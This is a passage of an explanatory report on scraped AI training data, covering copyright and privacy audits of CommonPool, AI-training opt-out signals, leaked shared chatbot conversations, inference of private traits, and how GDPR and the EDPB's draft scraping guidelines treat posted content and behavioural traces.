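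In 2025, Lee and colleagues audited CommonPool by searching for copyright notices in the captions, metadata and visible image text of 47.7 million English-language samples. They found 1.22 million notices and, by scaling up, estimated that the whole collection has at least 122 million. They also labelled 955 random images by hand and estimated that 9% to 13% of the collection has watermarks, which the software they tested often failed to identify correctly.

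Lee and colleagues read the terms of service for only the 50 domains that supplied the most images, which account for around 45% of the English samples. Of the samples from these domains, 60% came from sites whose terms prohibited scraping, but only about 3% came from sites that also ruled out AI. These terms belong to the company that stores each image, which is often a hosting service such as Amazon's. CommonPool records the address of the image file but not the page that displayed it, so nobody can use it to check the terms on a photographer's own website.

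CommonPool contains links and captions instead of pictures, so each new user has to download the images from the linked sites. By default, the download program does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler, so rules that name those crawlers do not stop it. Some site operators blocked Common Crawl, the archive from which CommonPool took its links, but probably after it had copied their pages, and the links still send CommonPool's users to their sites.

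### When a site and its users disagree

Longpre and colleagues estimated that sites made up mainly of users' contributions, such as forums and blog hosts, supplied 28% to 40% of the text in the three corpora, though with wide margins of error. The operators of these sites may permit training that the authors oppose. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, announced a partnership giving OpenAI access to its members' answers. Some members tried to delete or overwrite their answers in protest, but the site restored the text and suspended some of their accounts. Platforms can do this because their terms usually leave copyright with authors but give the platform a broad licence to reuse their writing.

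An operator may also shut out readers and crawlers that the authors would welcome. In October 2026 Reddit announced that it was "shifting to a logged-in experience" as search traffic dried up, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (Owen, 2026). A crawler without an account would presumably reach less of the site, and so would a stranger looking for advice, even if the member who wrote the advice wanted anyone to find it.

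Blocking crawlers can strengthen a platform's bargaining position. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a draft technical standard, notes that a contract can override a published preference. A platform can therefore refuse every crawler in robots.txt and sell the same posts privately. A developer who sees the refusal cannot tell whether the platform's members object to training or its owner wants to be paid for it.

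European privacy regulators nevertheless give such refusals some weight. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* argues that a file written for robots is a poor guide to people's wishes, and that giving it legal weight would disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in weaker rules. Zyte is right that the file records the operator's decision, but ignoring it would not reveal what the users want either.

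### Newer signals for AI training

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has spent nearly two years trying to improve on robots.txt. The IETF AIPREF working group's *Session Summary* (2025) records that the group was "back to square one" in November 2025 after its drafts failed to win final agreement. By August 2026, Keller and Thomson had a draft that defined AI training and search as separate uses, so that a site could refuse one and allow the other. The group had not yet agreed on the text, and anyone who received a site's preference would still be free to ignore that preference.

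On 30 October 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, written by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. An operator adds one rule that names AI training as the purpose, instead of naming each crawler in robots.txt. The rule can cover the whole site or only certain addresses. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will follow it from 1 February 2027 and that Google plans to do so early that year. Anthropic has begun building support, and OpenAI promises it "in the coming months" in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that the proposal has no official standing at the IETF but could become the usual method if enough websites adopt it.

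A single rule would solve the problem of incomplete lists that Longpre and colleagues found, at least for the companies that take part. Meta has not committed to it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, who called the rule "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR objects that the rule treats training as permitted until a publisher opts out.

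Abu-Fadel also reports that only 0.15% of about a billion recent requests from the four companies' crawlers were for robots.txt files. That is still about 1.5 million requests in 30 days across some 50 publishers' sites, or roughly 1,000 a day for each site, so the crawlers evidently fetch the files often. The figures do not show whether the crawlers follow them.

Individual authors gain less from the proposal because the site operator still writes the rule. The rule can apply to parts of a site, so a blog host could let each blogger opt out and list the addresses of those who do. This would be harder on a forum, where one page may contain posts by twenty people. Under Keller and Thomson's draft, the strictest preference prevails when preferences conflict. An author with a recognised way to refuse could therefore keep her work out of training even if the site allowed it, but she could not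 opt in if the site refused.

Neither proposal would do much to help people who object to training on their clicks, because outside crawlers do not collect clicks. Keller and Thomson also define AI training as adjusting a model that generates synthetic content. Even if someone could attach a preference to a browsing log, that definition would not cover training an ordinary recommendation system.

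The European Commission has been looking for signals that developers should recognise under the copyright opt-out. *Copyright & AI* reports that participants in a June 2026 workshop disagreed about the candidate signals and that the Commission postponed the next workshop. Creative Commons wants an agreed standard and an EU-wide registry of opt-outs, which might let authors refuse without going through a website's operator. Another option is to put the refusal in the file's own metadata, so that it is copied along with the file. The lobby group behind *Copyright & AI* opposes this, partly because websites routinely strip metadata. The group has a clear commercial interest, but this objection is sound. For example, a site that strips a photo's metadata to remove the coordinates of the photographer's home could also delete her refusal.

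## Scraped data that is hard to classify

A web page, like a photo file, can hold several kinds of footprint. A developer who wanted to train only on active footprints would first have to separate them from the passive ones.

### One forum page, part by part

Suppose the gardener returns to her forum as "ruth_grows_1958", writes that her tomatoes have split again, and attaches a photo from her phone. The forum displays the time, 5:52 a.m., beside her post. Another member replies, "Ask Denise Marsh on the end plot, she lost her whole crop while she was in hospital." A counter on the page shows 412 views.

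| Part of the page | Active for | Passive for |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the post | The gardener | Nobody |
| Username | The gardener | Nobody |
| Time of posting | Nobody | The gardener |
| Photo | The gardener | Anyone else who appears in it |
| Coordinates in the photo | Nobody, unless she added them herself | The gardener |
| Reply about Denise | The member who wrote it | Denise |
| View counter | Nobody | The readers, as a group |

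The gardener knows that the forum displays the time of her posts, and a single early-morning timestamp reveals little about her. Several hundred timestamps would show when she usually gets up and when she goes on holiday. The view counter is also a behavioural trace, but it identifies none of the readers and may include a scraper's own visit. The most sensitive fact on the page is Denise's stay in hospital, which another member posted deliberately. Denise may not know the page exists.

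Which of these parts reach a model depends on what the developer is collecting. A text corpus would include the sentence about Denise but not the photo. An image collection like CommonPool would include the photo and its caption but not the replies. According to Hong and colleagues, the program that downloads CommonPool also extracts each photo's embedded metadata, so it would collect the gardener's coordinates too.

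### What the CommonPool audit found

The audit that Hong and colleagues published in June 2025 gives some idea of how much of this material a large collection contains. They could not inspect all 12.8 billion samples, so in April 2025 they downloaded a random subset of 12.8 million. They used software to extract text from the images, then searched that text and the captions with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that looks for names, card numbers and other personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity numbers, so for documents such as passports and résumés, the researchers checked the flagged images by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

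To find résumés, for example, the researchers searched for keywords such as "curriculum vitae", which matched 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. They discarded illegible pages, templates and obvious fakes, which left 805. They then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city and a university. They found 168 matches. Multiplying by a thousand gives an estimate of 168,000 for the whole collection, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error.

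The figure of 136,000 is a cautious minimum because it leaves out everyone the researchers could not find online. Scaling up all 805 résumés that looked genuine would give about 800,000.

The table gives this estimate and four others. Hong and colleagues calculated the ranges for résumés and for unblurred faces. The other three figures scale up their counts and have no margin of error.

| Content | Count in the sample | Whole collection |
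|---|---|---|
| Résumés matched to a person online | 168 in 12.8 million | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces that the blurring tool missed | 854 in 100,000 | 100 to 119 million |
| Those in which the face is clearly a child's | 48 in 100,000 | About 6 million |
| Photos with precise coordinates | 28.6% of some 102,000 with location tags | About 29 million |
| Photos with precise coordinates and a full name | About 6% of those with coordinates | About 1.7 million |

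Most of the missed faces cover less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. Many of those people would be hard to recognise from the picture alone, so 100 million is not the number of people the collection exposes. A caption can still identify someone whose face is too blurry to recognise, and the researchers found a name in the caption or image for 52 of the 854.

The audit is better evidence of what the collection contains than of how the résumés got there. Of the 168 matched résumés, 134 came from servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and 20 of the 168 appeared on more than one image host. For example, a designer may have uploaded her résumé for employers to find, and a stranger may then have saved it to Pinterest as an example of good layout. Her upload is part of her active footprint, while the stranger's identical copy is part of her passive one.

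### People who did not post

The job seekers' résumés also contained details about other people, including referees' phone numbers, a father's name and children's dates of birth. *The Only Way is Ethics* (Ungless, Vitsakis et al., 2024), a guide for researchers who work with language models, advises distinguishing the people who produce data from the people who feature in it, because their rights may differ. A rule that allowed training on active footprints would have to specify whose footprints it covered. If it covered the uploader's, it would allow training on the referees' phone numbers.

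A rule that instead excluded anything that was passive for anyone would exclude most writing about other people. About 113,000 of the 12.8 million samples that Hong and colleagues examined mention a celebrity, and Donald Trump appears more than twice as often as anyone else. Few readers would want a president to be able to keep news reports about him out of a corpus on the grounds that he did not write them.

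News reports about private individuals are harder to judge. One caption in the audit names a high school student who attended a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photo. This is an active footprint, even though the newspaper published it, because the student deliberately shared the information with anyone who read the article. But the student agreed to appear in an article about an event, and a collection of captioned images keeps the student's name and sexual orientation without the article.

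Parents have more authority than strangers to post pictures of a young child, since they make most of the child's decisions. That authority depends on acting in the child's interests, but a parent who shares a birthday photo with relatives has not considered whether AI training would serve the child. The photo is part of the parent's active footprint but the child's passive one, since the child may be too young to know what a website is. The audit found a picture of a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. Pictures like this mostly came from news sites and blogs. The parents may well have agreed to their use there, perhaps to raise money for treatment, but the child will have to live with the caption long after the appeal ends.

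A 14-year-old who uploads a video of herself has acted deliberately, but adults do not usually treat a child's deliberate choices as final. A teenager's active footprint is therefore weaker evidence of permission than the same footprint from an adult.

Leaving out websites made for children would remove few pictures of children from a corpus. Hong and colleagues looked at 315 samples from sites in three American certification programmes for children's online privacy, and only 14 showed a child's face. That scales up to about 14,000 such samples in the whole collection, which contains about six million unblurred children's faces. The programmes cover only some children's sites, but the gap is so wide that most pictures of children must come from sites that adults use.

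### Registers and leaked files

Court records and land registers are usually passive footprints for the people they name, but some public records come from something the person wrote. Suppose Denise objects to a plan to build on the allotments, and the council publishes her letter online with her name and address. She wrote the letter deliberately and knew the council would publish it. But she could only object publicly or not at all, so the letter is weaker evidence than a blog post would be that she was willing to share what she wrote.

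Registers also change. When a court overturns a conviction or a debtor pays what she owes, an official corrects the entry. A corpus made before the correction keeps the old version, and its developer may have no reason to check. Public purposes, such as letting a buyer find out who owns a house, justify publishing registers, but they mostly depend on the entry being current. This is a reason for a model to look up a register when it needs to instead of learning from an old copy.

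Leaked files are easier to judge, though they are harder to detect. When a hospital's records end up on an open website by mistake, hardly anyone would defend training on them as a use of public data. Some leaked material is still an active footprint, such as a stolen e-mail, which its author wrote and sent on purpose. A rule that considered only whether she acted deliberately would not account for the problem with using the e-mail, which is that she addressed it to only one person.

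A scraper records that a page opened, which does not distinguish a leaked record from a blog post. One website supplied 0.4% of CommonPool, or about 50 million samples, and now shows visitors a login screen. Hong and colleagues could not tell whether the site added the login after the images were scraped or the images had leaked from behind it. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, because LAION distributed only links.

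### Posts that the author has deleted

If the gardener deletes her post a year later, it is still an active footprint, because the label depends on how the footprint arose and she wrote the post on purpose for strangers to read. A developer who relied on the label alone would treat the deleted post like one she was still happy to have online.

Every image in CommonPool was available when its makers finished the collection in March 2023. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer worked. About 35% of those failures were dead links, and in another 19% the server refused access. Hong and colleagues do not say how many people had deleted their own pictures, and a hosting company that closes down produces the same error message as a deleted picture.

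Deleting a picture from a website has more effect on a collection of links than on a stored copy, because developers who download the collection afterwards will not get the picture. But the caption, which may contain the person's name, stays in CommonPool's table. Copies on other hosts also remain available, and earlier downloads keep the picture. Developers could recheck every link before each new training run and discard samples that had disappeared, but they would lose some pages whose creators would have been glad to have them preserved, and they would send many extra requests to the remaining websites.

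### Chatbot conversations shared by link

Users of most chatbots can share a conversation by creating a link to a copy of it. Anyone with the link can open the page, and a search engine that finds the link may list the page. Sending the link to a friend still feels like sending a private message, because strangers cannot guess the address.

In the summer of 2025, reporters found personal ChatGPT conversations through Google. Fast Company described one in which a user wrote about their sex life, their unhappiness in a foreign country and the post-traumatic stress disorder they believed they had. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced by Search Engine Land, users had made these conversations searchable by choosing a chat to share and then ticking a box. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) quotes the box's label, "Make this chat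 discoverable", and the smaller text, which said that this "Allows it to be shown in web searches".

By most tests this is a more active footprint than an ordinary forum post, because the user was explicitly offered a wider audience and accepted. OpenAI still withdrew the option, which its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, said "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things."

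Willison, a programmer, explains why users might have misunderstood the label. To understand it, they had to know that a link can be impossible to guess and still open to anyone who has it, and that "web searches" meant search engines such as Google, not a search box on ChatGPT's own site. He adds that hardly anyone who shares a chat wants it on Google, so a sensible user could assume the box meant something else. Edward might reply that people are responsible for a box they tick without thinking, as the daydreaming board member was for missing the chairman's question. Even so, they agreed at most to a listing in search results, and the label did not mention AI training.

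Elon Musk's company xAI gave users less warning. It automatically published shared conversations with its chatbot, Grok, on Grok's website and left them open to search engines. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that search engines had listed more than 370,000 of these conversations, which included medical questions and at least one password. Two users whom *Forbes* contacted had not known their chats were public.

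Similar leaks of Claude conversations followed in September 2025 and July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* that some of the chats leaked in July 2026 contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (Axios, 2026) reports that business plans and other documents made with Claude also appeared in Google search results.

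| Chatbot | What the user did | What the user was told | Chats found through search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Created a link, then ticked a box | The chat could appear in web searches | Over 4,500 at first; nearly 100,000 in a later count |
| Grok, 2025 | Pressed "share" | No warning that the chat would be public | Over 370,000 |
| Claude, 2025 and 2026 | Created a link | "Anyone with a link" could see it | About 600, then thousands |

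Anthropic said that a person who shares a conversation is "making that content publicly accessible". It told Axios that search engines could find a link only after somebody had posted it publicly, such as on a forum. This may be true of most of the chats, but the user was not necessarily the one who posted the link, because anyone who received it could have done so. Tech2 notes that at least one user affected in 2025 told *Forbes* that they had not posted their chat anywhere. Anthropic could also have used a "noindex" tag, the standard way for a website to ask search engines to ignore a page, but The Decoder reports that the shared pages apparently lacked one.

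Removing the chats from search results did not remove the copies. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, notes that people had already archived and circulated some of the Claude conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had scraped a set of ChatGPT conversations that included discussions of confidential contracts and what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements.

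Researchers have also made shared chats into a public dataset. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how they searched the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses that begin like those of shared chats. A program then opened each link and saved the conversation. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations from five chatbots, 102,740 of them from ChatGPT. The paper suggests that the data could help to train models as well as test them. The licence allows only non-commercial research.

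Yan and colleagues write that users "voluntarily generated and shared" the links. Each user did press the share button, but an address in the Internet Archive does not show whether the user meant to reach the public or one colleague. The researchers also count it as an advantage that users did not know anyone was studying them, since people who know may behave differently. They contrast ShareChat with WildChat, a dataset whose makers offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations and knew who would receive them.

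Yan and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and did not bypass any logins. They used Presidio to remove names, phone numbers and other details, then checked the results. Hong and colleagues found Presidio unreliable enough to need checking by hand. It is also built to recognise particular kinds of detail, and a long account of someone's marriage may identify them without containing any. Other researchers are already reusing the conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a copy with 129,584 of them, downloaded in August 2026, a year after OpenAI withdrew its search option.

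### What deliberate posts give away

People who mean to publish a post to everyone can still disclose something in it by accident. Hong and colleagues found an image of a military document with a US social security number on it, and traced it to a social media account in the same person's name. The owner may have wanted to show friends a record of service and not noticed the number. The copy in CommonPool came from a second host, so deleting the original would not have kept the picture out of the dataset.

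A careful person could have covered up the number. Other disclosures are harder to avoid because they appear only when somebody compares one person's data with that of many others. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) reports a study of 58,466 American volunteers who had given access to their Facebook likes and profiles. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing liked, then reduced each row to 100 numbers that summarised the person's tastes. They looked for the combination of those numbers that best predicted a trait, and tested it on volunteers whose data they had not used to find it.

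Given one Democrat and one Republican, the method correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. It was right 95% of the time for a Black and a white volunteer, and 88% for a gay and a straight man. Guessing would have been right half the time. Fewer than 5% of the gay volunteers had links to explicitly gay groups, so most of the evidence came from likes that seemed to have nothing to do with sexuality. Some predictions were much weaker, such as whether a person's parents had separated before the person turned 21, where the method scored 60%.

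These percentages measure how often the method chose correctly between two people. If gay men were a small minority of those tested, fewer than 88% of the men it identified as gay would be gay. An advertiser or police force that used such predictions would make many mistakes, and a wrong guess about someone's sexuality can do as much harm as a correct one.

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers to learn which likes went with which traits, but a language model has already picked up such associations from its training data. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave models the public comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for traits such as age, income, occupation and home town. In one of their illustrations, a person complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre typical of Melbourne. The models' answers were compared with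 the judgments of people who had studied the same profiles. The first guess from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, matched those judgments about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched about 95% of the time. The test shows that models could match careful human readers at far lower cost, but not how often either was correct about the person.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended this to photos in which the person's appearance did not reveal the trait, such as views of rooms and streets. The best model tested was right up to 77.6% of the time. Models have improved greatly since these experiments, so the figures probably understate what current models can infer.

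Leaving the gardener's posts out of training would not protect her from this kind of inference. The researchers gave GPT-4 the comments to analyze, and anyone could do the same with her posts and a model that had not been trained on them. The model would have learned about hook turns from other people's writing. A developer can reduce the risk by training the model to refuse such requests, which restricts how people use it, but sorting the training data into active and passive footprints would hardly help.

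### Whether a developer could sort the data automatically

A modern corpus is too large to sort by hand, so a developer would need a program to do it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a corpus has one billion pages, and 2% of them, or 20 million, are passive, meaning that they mainly expose someone who did not choose to publish them. Suppose also that a classifier recognises 95% of the passive pages and wrongly flags 3% of the active ones as passive.

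| | Passive pages | Active pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed by the classifier | 19 million | 29.4 million | 48.4 million |
| Kept by the classifier | 1 million | 950.6 million | 951.6 million |

The classifier misses one million passive pages and discards 29.4 million active ones. About 61% of the pages it removes should have been kept, because active pages outnumber passive ones 49 to 1 and even a low error rate produces many mistakes. A developer with plenty of text could accept that loss, but each of the million passive pages it misses may expose somebody.

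A stricter classifier misses fewer passive pages but wrongly flags more active ones. If it caught 99% of the passive pages and wrongly flagged 10% of the active ones, 200,000 passive pages would remain and the corpus would lose 98 million active pages. People could check the flagged pages instead. At half a minute each, the 48.4 million pages flagged in the first version would take about 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 200 people.

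Existing tools have higher error rates than these hypothetical ones, even on simpler tasks. CommonPool's makers tested the program they used to find faces. It found about 91% of them, but roughly a quarter of what it marked as faces were not. Of the 3,634 images that matched the keyword search for résumés, only 805 were plausible résumés. Both tasks involve something visible in the image, whereas a classifier for active and passive footprints would have to infer what somebody intended.

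In the example, each page is also wholly active or wholly passive, whereas the gardener's page is a mix of both. A classifier could judge each post separately, but the more posts a page has, the more likely it is that at least one would be misjudged. If a thread has 20 harmless posts and the classifier wrongly flags 3% of such posts, independently of each other, the thread has a 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%, chance of losing at least one. Losing one answer from a discussion can make the rest hard to follow.

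A more basic difficulty is that nobody could measure the error rates from the pages alone. To learn that a classifier recognises 95% of passive pages, a developer needs a test set with known labels. A photo whose owner placed it on a map by hand may be identical to one whose phone added the coordinates. Human reviewers could give both the same label and be wrong about one. The only way to find out would be to ask the people concerned, and a developer who could do that could also ask them for permission.

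A program can do much better by looking for particular kinds of data, regardless of how they got there. It can delete coordinates, mask card numbers and skip web addresses that match the pattern Yan and colleagues used to find shared chats. Removing such data unnecessarily does little harm, since a model can learn to describe gardens without their locations. CommonPool's makers found that models trained with blurred faces performed about as well on their tests as models trained without the blurring. The blurring gave only partial protection, because the models could still guess people's race and gender much better than chance.

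Such filters would remove the gardener's coordinates but leave the sentence about Denise, which contains only a name and an ordinary remark. Masking every name would protect her but would also remove the mayor's name from a report on the council's spending. Neither woman wrote the page that names her, so both footprints are passive. The reason to treat them differently is that the mayor holds public office and Denise was in hospital.

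## How European law treats posted content and traces

European data protection law would also treat Denise differently from the mayor, because a hospital stay is health information and a council's spending is not. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied throughout the EU since 2018. The UK kept it in much the same form after leaving. The GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable living person, which includes both the gardener's posts and the forum's log of what she read. It has no separate categories for active and passive footprints, and whether she meant to share the data matters only at certain points in the legal analysis. A company that wants to train on the data must answer two legal questions.

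### A ground for processing and a ban on sensitive data

The company needs a legal basis for using the data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, but private developers can usually consider only consent and legitimate interests.

Consent under the GDPR is harder to obtain than the tacit kind Simmons described. It must be specific, informed and given through a clear affirmative act. The board members' silence was enough to agree to a new meeting time, but it could not have authorised anyone to use their personal data. GitHub's month of notice would also fail as consent, because it counted people in unless they opted out. A company that offers only an opt-out in Europe generally has to rely on legitimate interests instead.

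The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, sets out three conditions for that ground in its draft guidelines on scraping. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

Suppose a developer wants to scrape the gardener's forum to build a chatbot. The EDPB accepts that building one can be a legitimate interest. To show that it needs the data, the developer has to consider whether a narrower scrape or artificial data would work as well. It then has to weigh its interest against the effects on the gardener, taking into account how private the data is and what she could reasonably expect. She may object for reasons specific to her situation, and the developer must then stop using her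 data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the use of sensitive data, such as information about health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, and another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". This second exception is the closest the GDPR comes to distinguishing active from passive footprints, because it depends on what the person chose to disclose. But it only lifts the Article 9 ban, so a developer who trains on a patient's public blog about her illness still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

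The ban also covers data that reveals the listed kinds of information indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online. It held that publishing the name of an official's partner could disclose the official's sexual orientation, because readers could infer it from the name. By that reasoning, some of the Facebook likes that Kosinski and colleagues studied could be sensitive data too.

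### Visiting a site and publishing through it

In July 2023, the Court of Justice explained the exception for public data in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, had ordered Meta to stop combining people's Facebook accounts with records of what they did on other websites and apps unless they agreed. Meta obtained many of those records through tools built into other sites, such as the Like button. The German court that referred the case gave dating, health and party-political sites as examples of such sites.

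The Court held that a person who merely visits such a site does not make her interest in it public, even if she realises that the site's operator can see the visit. When she types something into the site or presses Like or Share, she makes that data public only if she has explicitly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to let an unlimited number of people see it.

This test is stricter than asking whether a footprint is active. A friends-only post fails it, although its author wrote it on purpose. Coordinates that a phone added to a photo without its owner noticing also fail. A like passes only if the person has knowingly made her likes visible to everyone. Denise's hospital stay fails because somebody else disclosed it. The ChatGPT users who ticked a box to make a conversation "discoverable" are a harder case. They made an explicit choice, but those who thought the box referred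 to a search within ChatGPT did not have full knowledge of the facts.

The Court also ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, the ban applies to the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item that no exception covers. Applied literally, this rule would make almost any large scraped corpus unlawful, because a billion web pages are bound to mention somebody's illness.

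Meta also argued that it needed the data to improve its product. The Court doubted that this could outweigh users' interests, because the tracking was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it. This doubt is relevant to companies that train AI on behavioural traces, since they often describe the training as product improvement. But Meta was tracking people across much of the web, and the Court left the final assessment to the German judges. A shop that trains a recommender on purchases from its own website has a better case.

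The Court's October 2024 decision in *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21) concerned Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb. He had mentioned his homosexuality at a panel discussion in Vienna that was open to the public and streamed online, but not on his Facebook profile. Facebook had nonetheless shown him advertisements aimed at gay people. The Court accepted that he might have manifestly made his sexual orientation public at the event, but held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, such as data from partner websites and apps, to personalise advertising.

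The exception therefore covers only a particular disclosure, not other data that reveals the same fact. If a blogger writes about her depression, a developer may be able to argue that she has made the post public, but not that she has made her searches for antidepressants public. The Court thus ruled out one way of using an active footprint to justify collecting a passive one. It also held that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without any limit on how long it keeps the data or what kind it uses.

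Neither judgment was about AI training. In both, Meta used data to target the people it came from, whereas a developer training a language model may not want to target anyone. That difference could help the developer show that its interests outweigh theirs. It helps less with the public-data exception, which depends on what a person chose to disclose.

### When traces need consent

A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, has a stricter rule for many behavioural traces. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, anyone who stores information on a user's device or reads information from it generally needs consent. Cookie banners exist because of this rule. The rule exempts what is technically necessary to provide a service the user has asked for, such as remembering the contents of a shopping basket.

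The gardener's posts need no such banner because she sends the text to the forum herself. In this respect, European law demands more for passive footprints than for active ones. But the rule concerns how a company gets data from the device, and it may not cover every record the company creates on its own servers. Training on the data afterwards is a further use, and the company needs a legal basis for it under the GDPR.

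The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. A site that recorded clicks in 2019 to count its visitors cannot assume that it may now train a model on them. The same principle applies to posts, but people who publish a post know that it may have unforeseen readers, a possibility that people whose clicks are counted have no reason to consider.

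### What the EDPB's draft says about scraping

The EDPB adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026* on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October. The draft shows how regulators read the GDPR, though the courts may read it differently. It covers private companies that scrape other people's websites to train generative AI, but excludes training on data that a company already holds. It therefore offers much guidance on posts but little on the click logs of a platform such as Pinterest.

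In paragraph 45 of its draft, the EDPB writes that posting personal data on a page open to everyone does not amount to consent to have it scraped for a specific purpose. The lack of a robots.txt file on a site does not count as consent either. The draft adds that a scraper's operator could seldom ask everyone for consent. A summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, describes consent as "effectively off the table".

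If a person published their data deliberately, that still counts in favour of a developer relying on legitimate interests. In paragraph 64, the EDPB suggests, as a rule of thumb, that people who have made their own data visible to everyone are more likely to expect others to process it. An article on an open blog is more public than a social media post with a restricted audience. Other relevant factors include the kind of website, any restrictions it places on scraping and whether the person is a child or a public figure.

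The rule of thumb has limits, because people may know that others reuse what they post but not expect every company to use every kind of data for every purpose. The EDPB adds that giving people the information the law requires does not by itself mean they can reasonably expect a use. This partly answers the worry that a company could create an expectation just by announcing a practice, although under the draft the announcement can still count as evidence.

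Three of the draft's examples show how much depends on things other than the act of posting.

| Example | Situation | EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Someone uploads data to an open platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells users it may happen | She can reasonably expect others to scrape it for AI development |
| 5 | The platform blocks robots and expressly forbids using its users' data to develop AI | She cannot reasonably expect this |
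| 7 | A developer uses only open sources where people have manifestly made the content public, respects copyright objections and adds safeguards against memorisation and harmful output | Its interests may generally prevail |

The upload is equally deliberate in examples 4 and 5, but the conclusions differ because of what each platform does and tells its users. The gardener's forum in 2012 resembles neither platform, because it neither warned her about AI training nor prohibited it. The rule of thumb suggests she could expect that strangers might reuse her post, but the post's age suggests otherwise.

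Example 4 also covers only one part of the balancing test. A developer could satisfy that part and still fail the test, for example if its model readily reproduced people's addresses. Example 7 concludes that the whole test is generally met, but only under demanding conditions. Besides taking the precautions in the table, the developer must list its sources in a public privacy policy and help people exercise their rights.

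The hardest condition to meet may be that the developer uses only content that people have manifestly made public. The draft refers to "the data subjects", a legal term for everyone the data is about. Denise is a data subject of the forum reply that mentions her, but she did not make it public. On a strict reading, a developer could not rely on example 7 if its corpus contained that forum page, or most other pages about private individuals. A looser reading would require only that each author published deliberately, but would leave Denise very little protection. The final guidelines would be more useful if they settled which reading is right.

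Example 6 concerns a company that collects public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. The company cannot rely on legitimate interests if it takes no extra steps to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. A podcaster may have published her voice as deliberately as a blogger published her words, but a tool that can imitate the podcaster's voice exposes her to greater risks.

### Data that people did not know was accessible

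Paragraph 66 of the draft comes closest to the idea of a passive footprint. It covers measures that a company can take when people's interests would otherwise outweigh its own. These include leaving out data that only logged-in users can see, and data on open pages if people cannot reasonably be considered aware that it is accessible.

The EDPB gives the example of a social network that sends scrapers data it doesn't show ordinary visitors, such as timestamps or access statistics. It also mentions online directories where anyone can look up a person's address. By the same logic, a developer should strip the coordinates from the gardener's photo but could keep the time she can see beside her post.

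These exclusions are possible safeguards in a balancing exercise. A company could include some login-only data if its other precautions were strong enough, although it would have a hard time arguing that members expected this. The draft is firmer about collecting less data in general. Under it, developers should avoid sites that oppose scraping and filter out categories they do not need, such as location or bank data, as well as details with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers.

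People would seldom learn directly that a developer had scraped their data. In one example, a developer collects posts going back 20 years from forums and social media, without names or other direct identifiers. The EDPB accepts that contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, so the developer may publish a notice on its own website instead. In another example, the data covers only two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people and includes their names and e-mail addresses, so the developer has to tell each of them. The gardener's case resembles the first example, so she would have to find a notice on the website of a company she might never have heard of.

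### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

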